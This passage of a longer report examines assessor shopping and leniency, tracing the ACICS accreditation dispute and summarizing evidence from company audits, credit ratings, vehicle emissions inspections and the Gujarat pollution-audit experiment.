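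The official objected mainly that the 2016 decision had required proof that every new policy worked. Under the regulations, staff are to consider the evidence available, and a new accreditor can qualify after approving only one college, so a missing track record can't count as an automatic failure. This is a good argument for new accreditors but a less convincing one for ACICS, whose track record the Department had already criticised in 2011. The official also argued in ACICS's defence that few accreditors verified placements at all, and that it is hard to check by telephone whether a graduate has a job or to decide whether the job is in the right field.

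Career staff were more critical, finding ACICS out of compliance with 57 of 93 criteria in a draft report on a separate application it had filed after losing recognition. ACICS said the draft contained many inaccuracies. The Department set the draft aside because the court had revived the original application.

The Department's inspector general examined both reviews and reported in March 2021 that the 2016 review had wrongly left out evidence, but that evidence supported the 2018 conclusions the inspector general's office checked.

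### A college without students

In February 2020, *USA Today* reported that it could find no evidence of students or faculty at Reagan National University, a South Dakota college that ACICS had accredited. The Department opened an inquiry nine days later. It was already examining two progress reports that DeVos had required and conducting another inquiry, begun after ACICS's public testimony and press reports raised doubts about the accreditor's finances and its oversight of two other colleges.

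Together, the four reviews found 12 instances of non-compliance across seven criteria. The Reagan inquiry accounted for five of them, including inadequate site visits and poor monitoring. NACIQI agreed with all but one of the findings, and on June 2, 2021, the senior official, Jordan Matsudaira, terminated ACICS's recognition.

| Decision | Criteria ACICS failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 21, including student achievement standards, site visits, competence of representatives, conflicts of interest, monitoring and enforcement | Recognition terminated |
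| December 2016 | At least five: its standards, and how it applied, monitored, enforced and reviewed them | Termination upheld on appeal |
| November 2018 | Two: competence of representatives and conflicts of interest | Recognition continued, with extra monitoring on four other criteria |
| June 2021 | Seven: resources, competence of representatives, distance education standards, site visits, independent analysis of colleges, consistency of decisions and monitoring | Recognition terminated |

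ACICS complained of unequal treatment and procedural faults. Its president, Michelle Edwards, had testified on the first day of NACIQI's meeting but could not unmute on the second. Matsudaira replied that Edwards had not asked for technical help and that ACICS had received extra time for written comments. ACICS also submitted new evidence to show that its reviewers had the required training. The evidence included CVs, which did not show that anyone had taken the course, and an attendance report for a session held a week after staff issued their final reports.

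ACICS argued in its appeal that politics and procedural defects had tainted the process since 2016 (Career Education Review, *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*). Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected the appeal on August 19, 2022, upholding the 2021 termination. ACICS (2022) called the decision "deeply flawed" and maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the criteria. It chose not to sue again and announced that it would dissolve.

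The final termination came six years and two months after NACIQI's vote and 11 years after the Department first listed 12 failings. The 2021 decision was supposed to take effect immediately, but Student Defense (2022), a legal advocacy group, noted a year later that the appeal had suspended it and that ACICS was still operating. The Department caused some of the delay itself. It had warned ACICS to expect further discussion at the autumn 2016 meeting, and if it had waited until then and read the missing evidence, the judge would not have had the ground on which its decision was overturned. Even then, a change of administration might have saved ACICS.

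### How large ACICS was

Published figures for 2016 enrolment at ACICS-accredited colleges range from just over 361,000 to nearly 800,000. ACICS's acting head, Bieda (2016), gave the highest figure in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Anthony Bieda for ACICS to NACIQI*. Three months later, ACICS estimated 600,000, according to Sutherland in *Department of Education Moves to Withdraw ACICS' Recognition*. The Center for American Progress counted 527,000 in 2017 but later gave the lowest figure, which was for June 2016.

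The Center's two figures probably measure different things. The 527,000 is an unduplicated 12-month count, which counts each person who enrolled at any point in the year once. The 361,000 looks like the number enrolled at one time, and it is close to Miller's figure of nearly 400,000. The gap is plausible for colleges that sell short courses, because a college with 100 places on a six-month course has 100 students on any given day but about 200 over a year.

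The Center's figures are 361,000 students enrolled at one time and 527,000 who attended over a year. ACICS's figure of 600,000 is closer to the annual one and may include students at colleges that took no federal aid. The Center's figures are the better guide, because ACICS's was an estimate that it had lowered by 200,000 since June.

The number of colleges also depends on how they are counted. ACICS approved about 725 campuses in 2016, but the Department treats a main campus and its branches as one college for student aid. ITT's 140 campuses therefore counted as two colleges, and ACICS had 269 in total. Miller removed colleges that had closed or were closing, grouped the rest by owner or brand, and arrived at about 174 organisations. This last figure matters most for accreditor shopping because a single owner could move dozens of campuses to a new accreditor with one decision.

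ACICS had shrunk greatly before it finally lost recognition. About 100 colleges remained in October 2018, according to Veterans Education Success' *Student Outcomes at Colleges Approved by the Accreditor ACICS* (2018), and Inside Higher Ed counted 59 in June 2021. By August 2022 the Department was dealing with only 27, which enrolled about 5,000 students according to Higher Ed Dive. ACICS's own count was higher, at 44 institutions with 67 campuses, because it included campuses that took no part in federal student aid, about a third of the 67.

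ACICS kept losing colleges even after DeVos restored its recognition. Its approval again gave colleges access to the same federal student aid as any other recognized accreditor's, but they had reason to doubt that the recognition would last, and that risk made ACICS a poor choice however lenient it was.

### Colleges that joined ACICS

The best evidence of shopping concerns Westwood College, a for-profit chain. In 2011 ACICS accredited several Westwood campuses that ACCSC had previously accredited. ACCSC's executive director later told a congressional committee that Westwood had explained the move by saying it was "unable to meet our standards particularly with regard to student achievement". This testimony is second-hand, and an accreditor that had lost a member would naturally prefer to attribute the loss to its high standards, but the explanation fits the rules each accreditor published.

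ACICS required colleges to place 60% of graduates in jobs and to retain 60% of their students. ACCSC required a 68% placement rate and, instead of a retention rate, a completion rate between 36% and 84%, depending on the length of the programme. Completion is the harder test for longer programmes, because students have to finish as well as return. The Distance Education Accrediting Commission was more lenient on paper than ACICS, as it set no minimum for placement, retention or completion.

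Kaplan, another chain, moved all its nationally accredited campuses to ACICS around the time ACCSC and the Council on Occupational Education sanctioned some of them over student achievement. Kaplan's owner, the Washington Post Company, disclosed the sanctions and the move in its 2013 annual report. The timing is suspicious, but dealing with one accreditor instead of three can also save a company work. Miller says only that other accreditors' actions "may have encouraged" such moves.

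These two cases show that colleges under pressure from one accreditor could get accredited by ACICS instead, but not how common this was. Miller looked specifically for failures at ACICS, so the cases are not a representative sample of its members, and there is no comparable count of colleges that joined because ACICS was cheaper or better suited to their courses.

Of the 676 ACICS colleges with data, 554 were in the bottom third nationally for loan repayment, but these figures don't show why. ACICS might have attracted weak colleges or let sound ones decline. Its colleges might also, as ACICS argued, have served students who would struggle anywhere. NACIQI heard that 74% of their undergraduates received Pell grants, federal aid for students from poorer families. Miller replied that whether students complete their degrees is typically the strongest predictor of default. But students' circumstances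 also affect whether they finish, so Miller's point doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the colleges, let alone to their accreditor.

The official decisions do not establish a motive for ACICS's leniency. ACICS had a financial reason to keep its large members. Colleges or companies that had faced investigations, lawsuits or settlements received 52% of the federal aid that went to ACICS colleges over three years. But poor training and weak procedures could also have led to many of its lenient decisions, and an accreditor can fail the federal criteria in either case.

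### Where its colleges went

When ACICS lost recognition in December 2016, its colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor or lose federal aid. The Center for American Progress' *What's Up With ACICS Colleges?* found in May 2017 that 199 of the 269 colleges had applications under way. Another 11 had already moved to a new accreditor, and all but one of those had applied before ACICS lost recognition. Another 52 had closed, announced that they would close or lost federal aid. The remaining seven were at immediate risk.

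By the deadline in June 2018, 111 colleges had a new accreditor, 61 had closed and 85 had not found a new accreditor. The Center's categories do not account for the other 12 of the 269. Some closures had other causes. ITT, for example, had shut before the termination. Acceptance rates differed greatly among the four accreditors that received the most applications from ACICS colleges.

| Accreditor | Initial applications | Approved by June 2018 | Approval rate |
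|---|---|---|---|
| Accrediting Bureau of Health Education Schools (ABHES) | 34 | 31 | 91% |
| Council on Occupational Education | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| ACCSC | About 92 | 48 | 52% |
| Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training (ACCET) | 44 | 3 | 7% |

The accreditors in the table saw different applicants, so it should not be read as a ranking of leniency. ABHES specialises in health education and may have attracted stronger colleges. ACCET had to consider some of the weakest, including Virginia College, a chain owned by Education Corporation of America. ACCET rejected the chain because 31 of 33 campuses missed the accreditor's minimum graduation and placement rates. The company objected that ACCET had reviewed fewer than half its campuses and given it only two weeks to reply. The company had also bought the Kaplan campuses that moved to ACICS years earlier, and ACCET repeatedly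 put off a decision on those.

ACCET was cautious even though approving the applications would have increased its membership by about 70%. An assessor that cared only about fees would have approved most of them. After ACICS collapsed, the remaining accreditors may have been more inclined than usual to be strict, since they had just seen what could happen to a lax one.

Robinson and Klebs (2023), in *On to the Next*, a report for the think tank Third Way, traced the same 269 colleges to 2022. By then 118 had closed or lost federal aid. Of the 131 they could follow, 52 had moved to ACCSC and 28 to ABHES, while 22 were still looking for an accreditor. They worried that ACCSC was becoming a new refuge for low-quality colleges. Nearly 60% of the colleges that had moved there, among those they could assess, offered students no financial return, measured by what students paid and how much more they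 earned than high school graduates.

However, Westwood had reportedly left ACCSC because the accreditor's standards were too high. Colleges also had an innocent reason to go there. The law firm Cooley noted in its *ACICS/ACCSC Comparison Analysis* that ACCSC was the national accreditor closest to ACICS in the range of programmes it could approve. The earnings figures show that ACCSC took in weak colleges, but not whether it made them improve or turned away worse ones.

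The fate of the last 27 is less well documented. Of these, the Inter-American Defense College already had a new accreditor when the final decision came, and Texas Health and Science University had received a rejection in February 2022. Republic Report's *With ACICS Closing Soon, What's Going On With Its Remaining Schools?* (2023) found that California Aeronautical University had moved to ACCSC and that others were trying to.

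One of those was Southern Technical College, whose former owners had moved four of its seven campuses to ACCSC in 2018 and kept three with ACICS. The current management did not know why. The former owners may have expected those three to fail a stricter review, but the split does not prove it.

### The grace period and who paid

Federal law lets the Department provisionally certify colleges for up to 18 months after their accreditor loses recognition. In *Termination of recognition of the Accrediting Council on Independent Colleges and Schools*, a letter to state authorities and other accreditors, Kvaal (2022) explained that an accreditor's loss of recognition is not in itself direct evidence against the colleges it approved. The grace period keeps good colleges from losing aid because their accreditor was bad, but it also lets poor colleges go on enrolling students.

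The Department tried to limit this risk with earlier deadlines. After the 2016 termination, a college without an application under way by March 2017 had to warn its students and produce a "teach-out" plan for how they could finish if it closed. By October, a college had to show that a new accreditor had visited, or lose aid for new students and provide a financial guarantee. The deadlines got colleges to apply, but the final one never took effect because DeVos restored ACICS about ten weeks before it. This spared most of the 85 colleges without a new accreditor, which enrolled nearly 111,000 students and received $772 million in federal aid in the 2016–17 academic year.

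The 2022 rules were tougher, barring colleges from enrolling new students who would be unable to finish within the 18 months. This protected students from being stranded but cut off much of the income of colleges with long courses. The time limit was also tight. One researcher told Higher Ed Dive that a new accreditation usually takes 18 months to two years. In May 2023, nine months before the deadline, a Republic Report writer posed as a prospective student and found several colleges still advertising courses that would run well past it. Southern Technical College said it made applicants sign a form explaining the problem and would not charge them for aid they failed to receive.

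Some students lost their college. Delta Career Education Corporation phased out seven campuses in 2017 and blamed the uncertainty over ACICS, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Small For-Profit Chain Closes 7 Campuses* (2017). It is hard to say how many other closures the termination caused. Only eight colleges, with 7,500 students, closed in the first five months after it, and the Center for American Progress thought financial trouble across the sector might have closed them anyway.

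ACICS's continued recognition also harmed students. Harris (2016), then California's attorney general, told the Department that students had relied on ACICS's approval when they stayed at Corinthian. Many lost money and time pursuing jobs that rarely materialised, and veterans among them used up education benefits they could not get back.

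## Observational studies of shopping in audits, credit ratings and vehicle inspections

Westwood's and Kaplan's moves to ACICS look like shopping, but two college chains are too few to establish how often clients shop or how much leniency they gain from it. Researchers have searched thousands or even millions of records from company audits, credit ratings and vehicle inspections for the patterns that shopping would produce. They had no control over who hired whom, so every result might have a more innocent explanation.

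### Company auditors

A useful test for auditor shopping compares the opinion a company receives after switching auditors with the one it would have received from its old auditor. Checking only whether opinions improve after a switch is a poor test, because a company in trouble may get a bad opinion from any auditor. The old auditor's opinion can't be observed after a switch, so Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated it for companies in the UK.

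The method has four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts whether a company will receive an unfavourable opinion, using its finances, its previous opinion and whether it has changed auditor. The model lets a change of auditor help some companies and hurt others.
2. Use the model to give each company two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches. One of these matches what the company did, and the other is an estimate for the opposite decision.
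3. Subtract the probability after switching from the probability after staying. The result is what the company stands to gain by switching, and it can be negative.
4. Test whether companies that stood to gain more were more likely to switch.

Two invented companies show why the second probability matters.

| Company | Chance of an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor | Chance from a new auditor | Decision |
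|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | Switches |
| B | 20% | 35% | Stays |

Each company made the choice that gave it the lower chance of a bad opinion. If both had made the opposite choice, their average chance would have been 47.5% instead of 32.5%. But a simple comparison would make switching look useless, because the company that switched had a 45% chance of a bad opinion and the one that stayed had a 20% chance.

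Lennox found that UK companies' decisions tended to favour them in this way. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) then applied the method to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, as one would expect if companies waited until they could guess the auditor's opinion. By this estimate, about five in six dismissals had other motives, which fits the SEC's impression in the 1980s that most changes of auditor were innocent.

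The main rival explanation is that companies act on information missing from the model. A company that has just secured new funding might hire a bigger auditor and also deserve a cleaner opinion, and the improvement would appear in the model as an effect of the new auditor. A new auditor might also miss a problem because it knows the business less well, as DeFond and colleagues pointed out, even if the client switched only to save money. The late timing of the American dismissals makes such explanations less likely, although disputes over fees and delays also tend to peak late in the audit.

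Later work suggests that the form of shopping varies by country. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) applied Lennox's method to a long run of Spanish data and found successful shopping by companies that changed audit firm, but none by companies that changed only the partner, the individual in charge of the audit. An earlier study of China by Chen and others had found that companies also shopped successfully for partners. A client that moves to a more lenient partner at the same firm has no change of auditor to report, so official records would miss it.

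### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a prediction, so researchers can compare it with what later happened to the borrower. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) makes this comparison for corporate bonds between 1995 and 2006, when a third agency, Fitch, was becoming a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of the period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. This uneven growth let Becker and Milbourn check whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch gained most.

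The study found that as Fitch's market share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the yields investors demanded on the bonds. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer "investment grade" ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

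Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the companies there had probably not become harder to judge. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to growth in borrowing and to several measures of profitability. The causal claim is still open to dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), adding controls for the reasons Fitch's share might differ between industries, and weighed it against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

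If competition did make ratings worse, it probably wasn't because issuers dropped strict agencies. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were adding Fitch and keeping the other two. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. This would be closer to capture than to shopping, because the older agencies became more lenient with clients they still had.

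Competition doesn't always push credit ratings up. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* compares government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share. They gave lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators also appears to have weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

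Agencies had more room for judgment when they rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds or loans and divides the income from them into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the pool as a whole is risky. Issuers want the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors pay more for it. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported. In a working paper version, they put the average excess at 12.1% for CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. If the model supported an AAA tranche of $500 million, the issuer would typically have got about $560 million.

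An agency can have good reasons to overrule its model, such as an unusually capable CDO manager, but Griffin and Tang found that the likely reasons explained little of the adjustments. CDOs got larger adjustments when the model supported only a small AAA tranche, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected knowledge about the deals, the adjusted CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. The agency may still have made an honest mistake about the kinds of CDO that the financial crisis hit hardest.

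*Rating Shopping or Catering?* examines whether issuers were choosing between agencies or the agencies were matching each other. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating, although investors had paid extra for the second. If issuers had only been discarding the stricter agency's opinion, the tranches with one rating should have done worse. (Riskier deals may have needed two ratings to sell.) An agency also went further beyond what its model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is catering, in which an agency gives the client what it could have got elsewhere. The client's freedom to shop creates the pressure to cater even if the client never shops, so the records may show no shopping.

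### Vehicle inspections

Drivers gain little from an honest emissions test, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. California required most drivers to get an emissions certificate every two years and let private garages issue it. Hubbard (2001, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*) studied 7,519 vehicles tested at 29 firms in Fresno in the second half of 1992, and found 1990 results for about a third of them. Among drivers who used one of the 29 firms in both years, 72% of those who had passed in 1990 returned to the same firm, compared with 56% of those who had failed. After adjusting for prices, types of firm and other differences, Hubbard estimated that a pass made a driver about 30% more likely to return.

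Drivers also avoided garages that failed many other people's cars, even though regulators had prevented publication of the failure rates. Newcomers to Fresno did so about as much as established residents, so information about the garages seems to have spread quickly. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually reduce a firm's monthly inspection revenue by an average of $97.69, when a typical test cost about $29.

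Hubbard found no sign that drivers who failed left for an innocent reason, such as wanting a garage better suited to an ailing car. They chose the same sorts of firms as drivers who left after passing. Hubbard also found no sign that the pattern arose because people who move around a lot both change garages and drive dirtier cars, since cars new to the area were no more likely to fail.

Drivers may reward garages for honest passes as well as false ones, because a garage can also fail a sound car to sell repairs, and drivers have good reason to punish that. Hubbard's earlier work gives better evidence of false passes. It compared private tests with roadside tests that state officials carried out on randomly chosen cars, and Hubbard concluded that private inspectors' actions had cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Some owners may have prepared their cars for a scheduled test.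 But newer cars tested at dealers, where a warranty covered emissions repairs, were no less likely to fail than in the state's tests, so inspectors apparently helped when the driver would otherwise have had to pay.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, examined vehicle inspections after a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles that the new limits put at risk of failing passed immediately, leaving owners little time to repair them.

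Garages therefore had a motive to be lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether those with more competitors were more lenient, using 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. The pass rate averaged 93%, and each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points, equivalent to about one failure in a hundred becoming a pass. The rise was 0.09 points after controlling for location and for each car's age, mileage, make and model.

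An effect this small could easily come from something else about crowded areas, such as garages learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. Fleet stations, which test only their own organisation's vehicles, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. Competition also made almost no difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

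A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provided further evidence. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the computer's memory, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete self-checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, so the trick was harder to use on them. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. Neighbourhood differences seem unlikely to explain such a sharp break at one model year.

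Bennett and colleagues describe new stations as leading a "race to the bottom" because each competitor raised a new station's pass rate about four times as much as an established one's. But with no competitors nearby, new stations had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones. On these estimates, new stations were more lenient than established ones only if they had at least five competitors within 0.2 miles, and about 70% of all stations had one or none.

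Newer evidence suggests that the New York study missed most of competition's effect because drivers there already had plenty of choice. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. Between 2015 and 2024 it let additional firms into 13 markets outside Santiago. The researchers followed individual cars aged ten years or more at existing stations in these markets, and used 49 other markets for comparison. Pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points after a competitor arrived. Emissions pass rates rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars as before.

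Most of the increase came when a second firm entered a market that had only one, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found virtually no effect. Santiago's stations may still have been lenient, because one more nearby would change very little if nearly all of them already were.

Chilean vehicle inspection stations can't repair cars, so they competed only for test fees. Competition seems to have made them lenient even though they risked losing their licences and government agents made unannounced visits every week.

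The main doubt about the Chilean result is that the government added firms mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, and pass rates began to rise about six months before the new stations opened. Barahona and colleagues think existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes before the competition arrived, but some other local change could have begun at the same time. The estimates are also smaller and less precise if they aren't adjusted for each station's long-term trend.

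Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a competitor entered. That is a large increase to attribute to vehicle inspections. The estimate is also imprecise and based on only seven such areas, and the effect fades after two years. Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to fix bad brakes.

### An insurance rater that entered with stricter standards

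Competition had a different effect when S&P began rating American insurers on their ability to pay claims. Until the late 1980s, A.M. Best had been almost the only agency doing this. In *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of property and liability insurers from 1989 to 2000. When both rated the same insurer in the same year, they agreed in 57.7% of cases. S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% and the higher one in 4.0%.

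Insurers chose whether to pay for an S&P rating, and those that did may have expected a good one. This would make S&P look more generous than it was. Doherty and colleagues first modelled which of Best's clients also went to S&P, then allowed for that choice when they compared the ratings. S&P's ratings were on average 0.35 of a grade lower than Best's. After the correction, the estimated difference in standards was 0.43 of a grade, so insurers' choices had made the gap look 0.08 of a grade smaller.

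Doherty and colleagues also used public accounts to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the estimated chance was 56% lower for the average insurer rated by S&P than for the average insurer rated by Best. But the two agencies' average ratings were very similar, so an insurer generally had to be safer to get the same grade from S&P.

Part of this gap may come from wording, because Doherty and colleagues matched the two scales using the agencies' own descriptions of each grade. From 1991, S&P also published ratings of insurers that hadn't asked for one, using only public data, and until late 1994 it gave none of them more than a middling BBB. Receiving an unsolicited rating had little measurable effect on whether an insurer bought a full one, although some insurers might have paid for a full rating just to replace the unsolicited one.

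The insurers' customers gave them a better reason to seek a strict rating. A business that buys liability cover needs its insurer to be able to pay years later, and brokers often wouldn't recommend an insurer that Best had rated below A−. Best's grades were broad, so a strong insurer could have the same grade as a much weaker one. The strong insurer could stand out by getting a second rating from a stricter agency. Insurers that sold mainly to households were less likely to pay for a second rating. State funds protect households if an insurer fails, so they have less reason to care about its finances.

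About 83% of insurers that requested a new S&P rating already had one from Best, which they couldn't hide by going to S&P. No regulation required them to have an S&P rating, so one that didn't convince customers would have been a waste of money. Bond issuers, by contrast, can profit from an unconvincing rating if it satisfies the rules that limit many investors to highly rated bonds.

Doherty and colleagues suggest that the number of agencies may also matter, since the number rating insurers rose from one to two, while the number rating bond issuers rose from two to three. The Chilean results make this unlikely to be the main explanation, because adding a second firm there made car tests more lenient. The results differed because Chilean drivers, unlike insurers, had nobody to impress by passing a strict test.

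S&P's arrival may even have improved Best's own ratings. In 1992, Best split its A+ grade into A++ and A+ and its B+ grade into B++ and B+, with tougher requirements for the new grades. Buyers could then tell apart insurers that had previously shared a grade. Doherty and colleagues note that the timing alone doesn't prove that Best was responding to S&P. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more stringently than US regulators do.

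Insurers have different incentives when they invest. They generally need less capital to back highly rated assets, so a generous rating saves them money. *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) reports growing criticism that smaller agencies may be understating the risk of the private loans that insurers buy. An insurer can therefore benefit from both a strict rating of itself, which reassures its customers, and a lenient rating of its assets, which satisfies its regulator.

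### Missing assessments and missing assessors

Vehicle inspection studies are the most convincing evidence that client choice makes assessors more lenient, partly because New York and Chile record failed tests as well as passes. Researchers can see how often a station fails cars and, in Chile, follow the same car from one station to another. Data on audits and ratings usually contain only the final published result, not an auditor's earlier warning of a bad opinion or a preliminary rating that the issuer turned down.

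Gaps in the public record can hide shopping completely. If clients privately consult several equally strict assessors and publish only the best result, researchers will find no switching and no difference between the assessors. The published results will also understate how often each assessor fails a client.

Comparisons between assessors also fail when all of them have become lenient together. Researchers then need a benchmark from outside the market, such as California's roadside tests or the later defaults of rated companies. Such benchmarks are scarce where the government does no testing and failures are rare. Even with good data, it is hard to separate the effect of letting clients choose their assessors from other differences between markets. That makes the trial in Gujarat, India, which changed how auditors were chosen and paid, especially valuable.

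Assessors that nobody hires leave even less evidence. A strict auditor may lose a contract by being frank about a doubtful asset, and a strict garage may close because drivers have learned to avoid it. In New York, 2,234 stations stopped testing during the four years of the study, but the data don't show how many of them lost customers by being honest. Lennox's method doesn't solve this problem, because it estimates the opinion a company could expect from a new auditor in general, not what the firms the company had approached and rejected told it. To measure shopping directly, researchers would need a list of every assessor a client had approached, hired or not, along with any drafts and abandoned assessments, and none of these studies had such a list.

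## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers ran the Gujarat trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants in 2009 and 2010. They changed who chose and paid the auditor at some plants, left the old rules in place at the others, and compared the audit reports.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke and reported the results to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

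Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable, despite strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

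The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers picked an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
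4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' in both groups. The first two rows are calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined, and the other two are for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke.

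| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particulates just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points higher than the colleges found. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Under the old system, particulate readings clustered just under the limit, apparently because auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. Plants carefully doing the minimum could also have produced this cluster, but the colleges found 59% of the old-system readings above the limit.

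Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported 18 percentage points less compliance at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on more honest firms joining the trial. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the two groups had similar submission rates, and adjusting for the missing plants changed the results little.

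Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more accurately. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution, but the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

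The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Without a regulator willing to act, more truthful audits might not have changed anything at the plants.

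### What the accuracy bonus reveals

The researchers tested all the reforms as one package, so the results can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. With only 473 plants, they could not have obtained useful estimates for each part separately.

They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If a plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone occasionally checks the work. An assigned auditor on a low fee may not be able to afford the measurements. A better-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings, or also take a bribe from the plant.

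The bonus started a year later than the rest of the package, so its effect can be partly separated from that of the other changes. Reported pollution at new-system plants fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year, while reports from old-system plants stayed roughly flat. Real emissions are unlikely to have risen at just that moment, so the auditors had probably still been understating pollution in the first year, even though the plants could neither choose nor pay them and the auditors knew that back-checks were possible.

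This evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus began at the same time for every auditor in the new system. The researchers also explained the bonus by applying the scoring formula to each auditor's first-year readings, so some auditors may have become more careful because they learned how closely the researchers could measure their errors. The group of firms in the new system also changed between the years, growing from 18 to 27.

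There is also tentative evidence that back-checks work on their own. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at old-system plants, which still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that any auditor's readings might now be checked.

### What Gujarat kept

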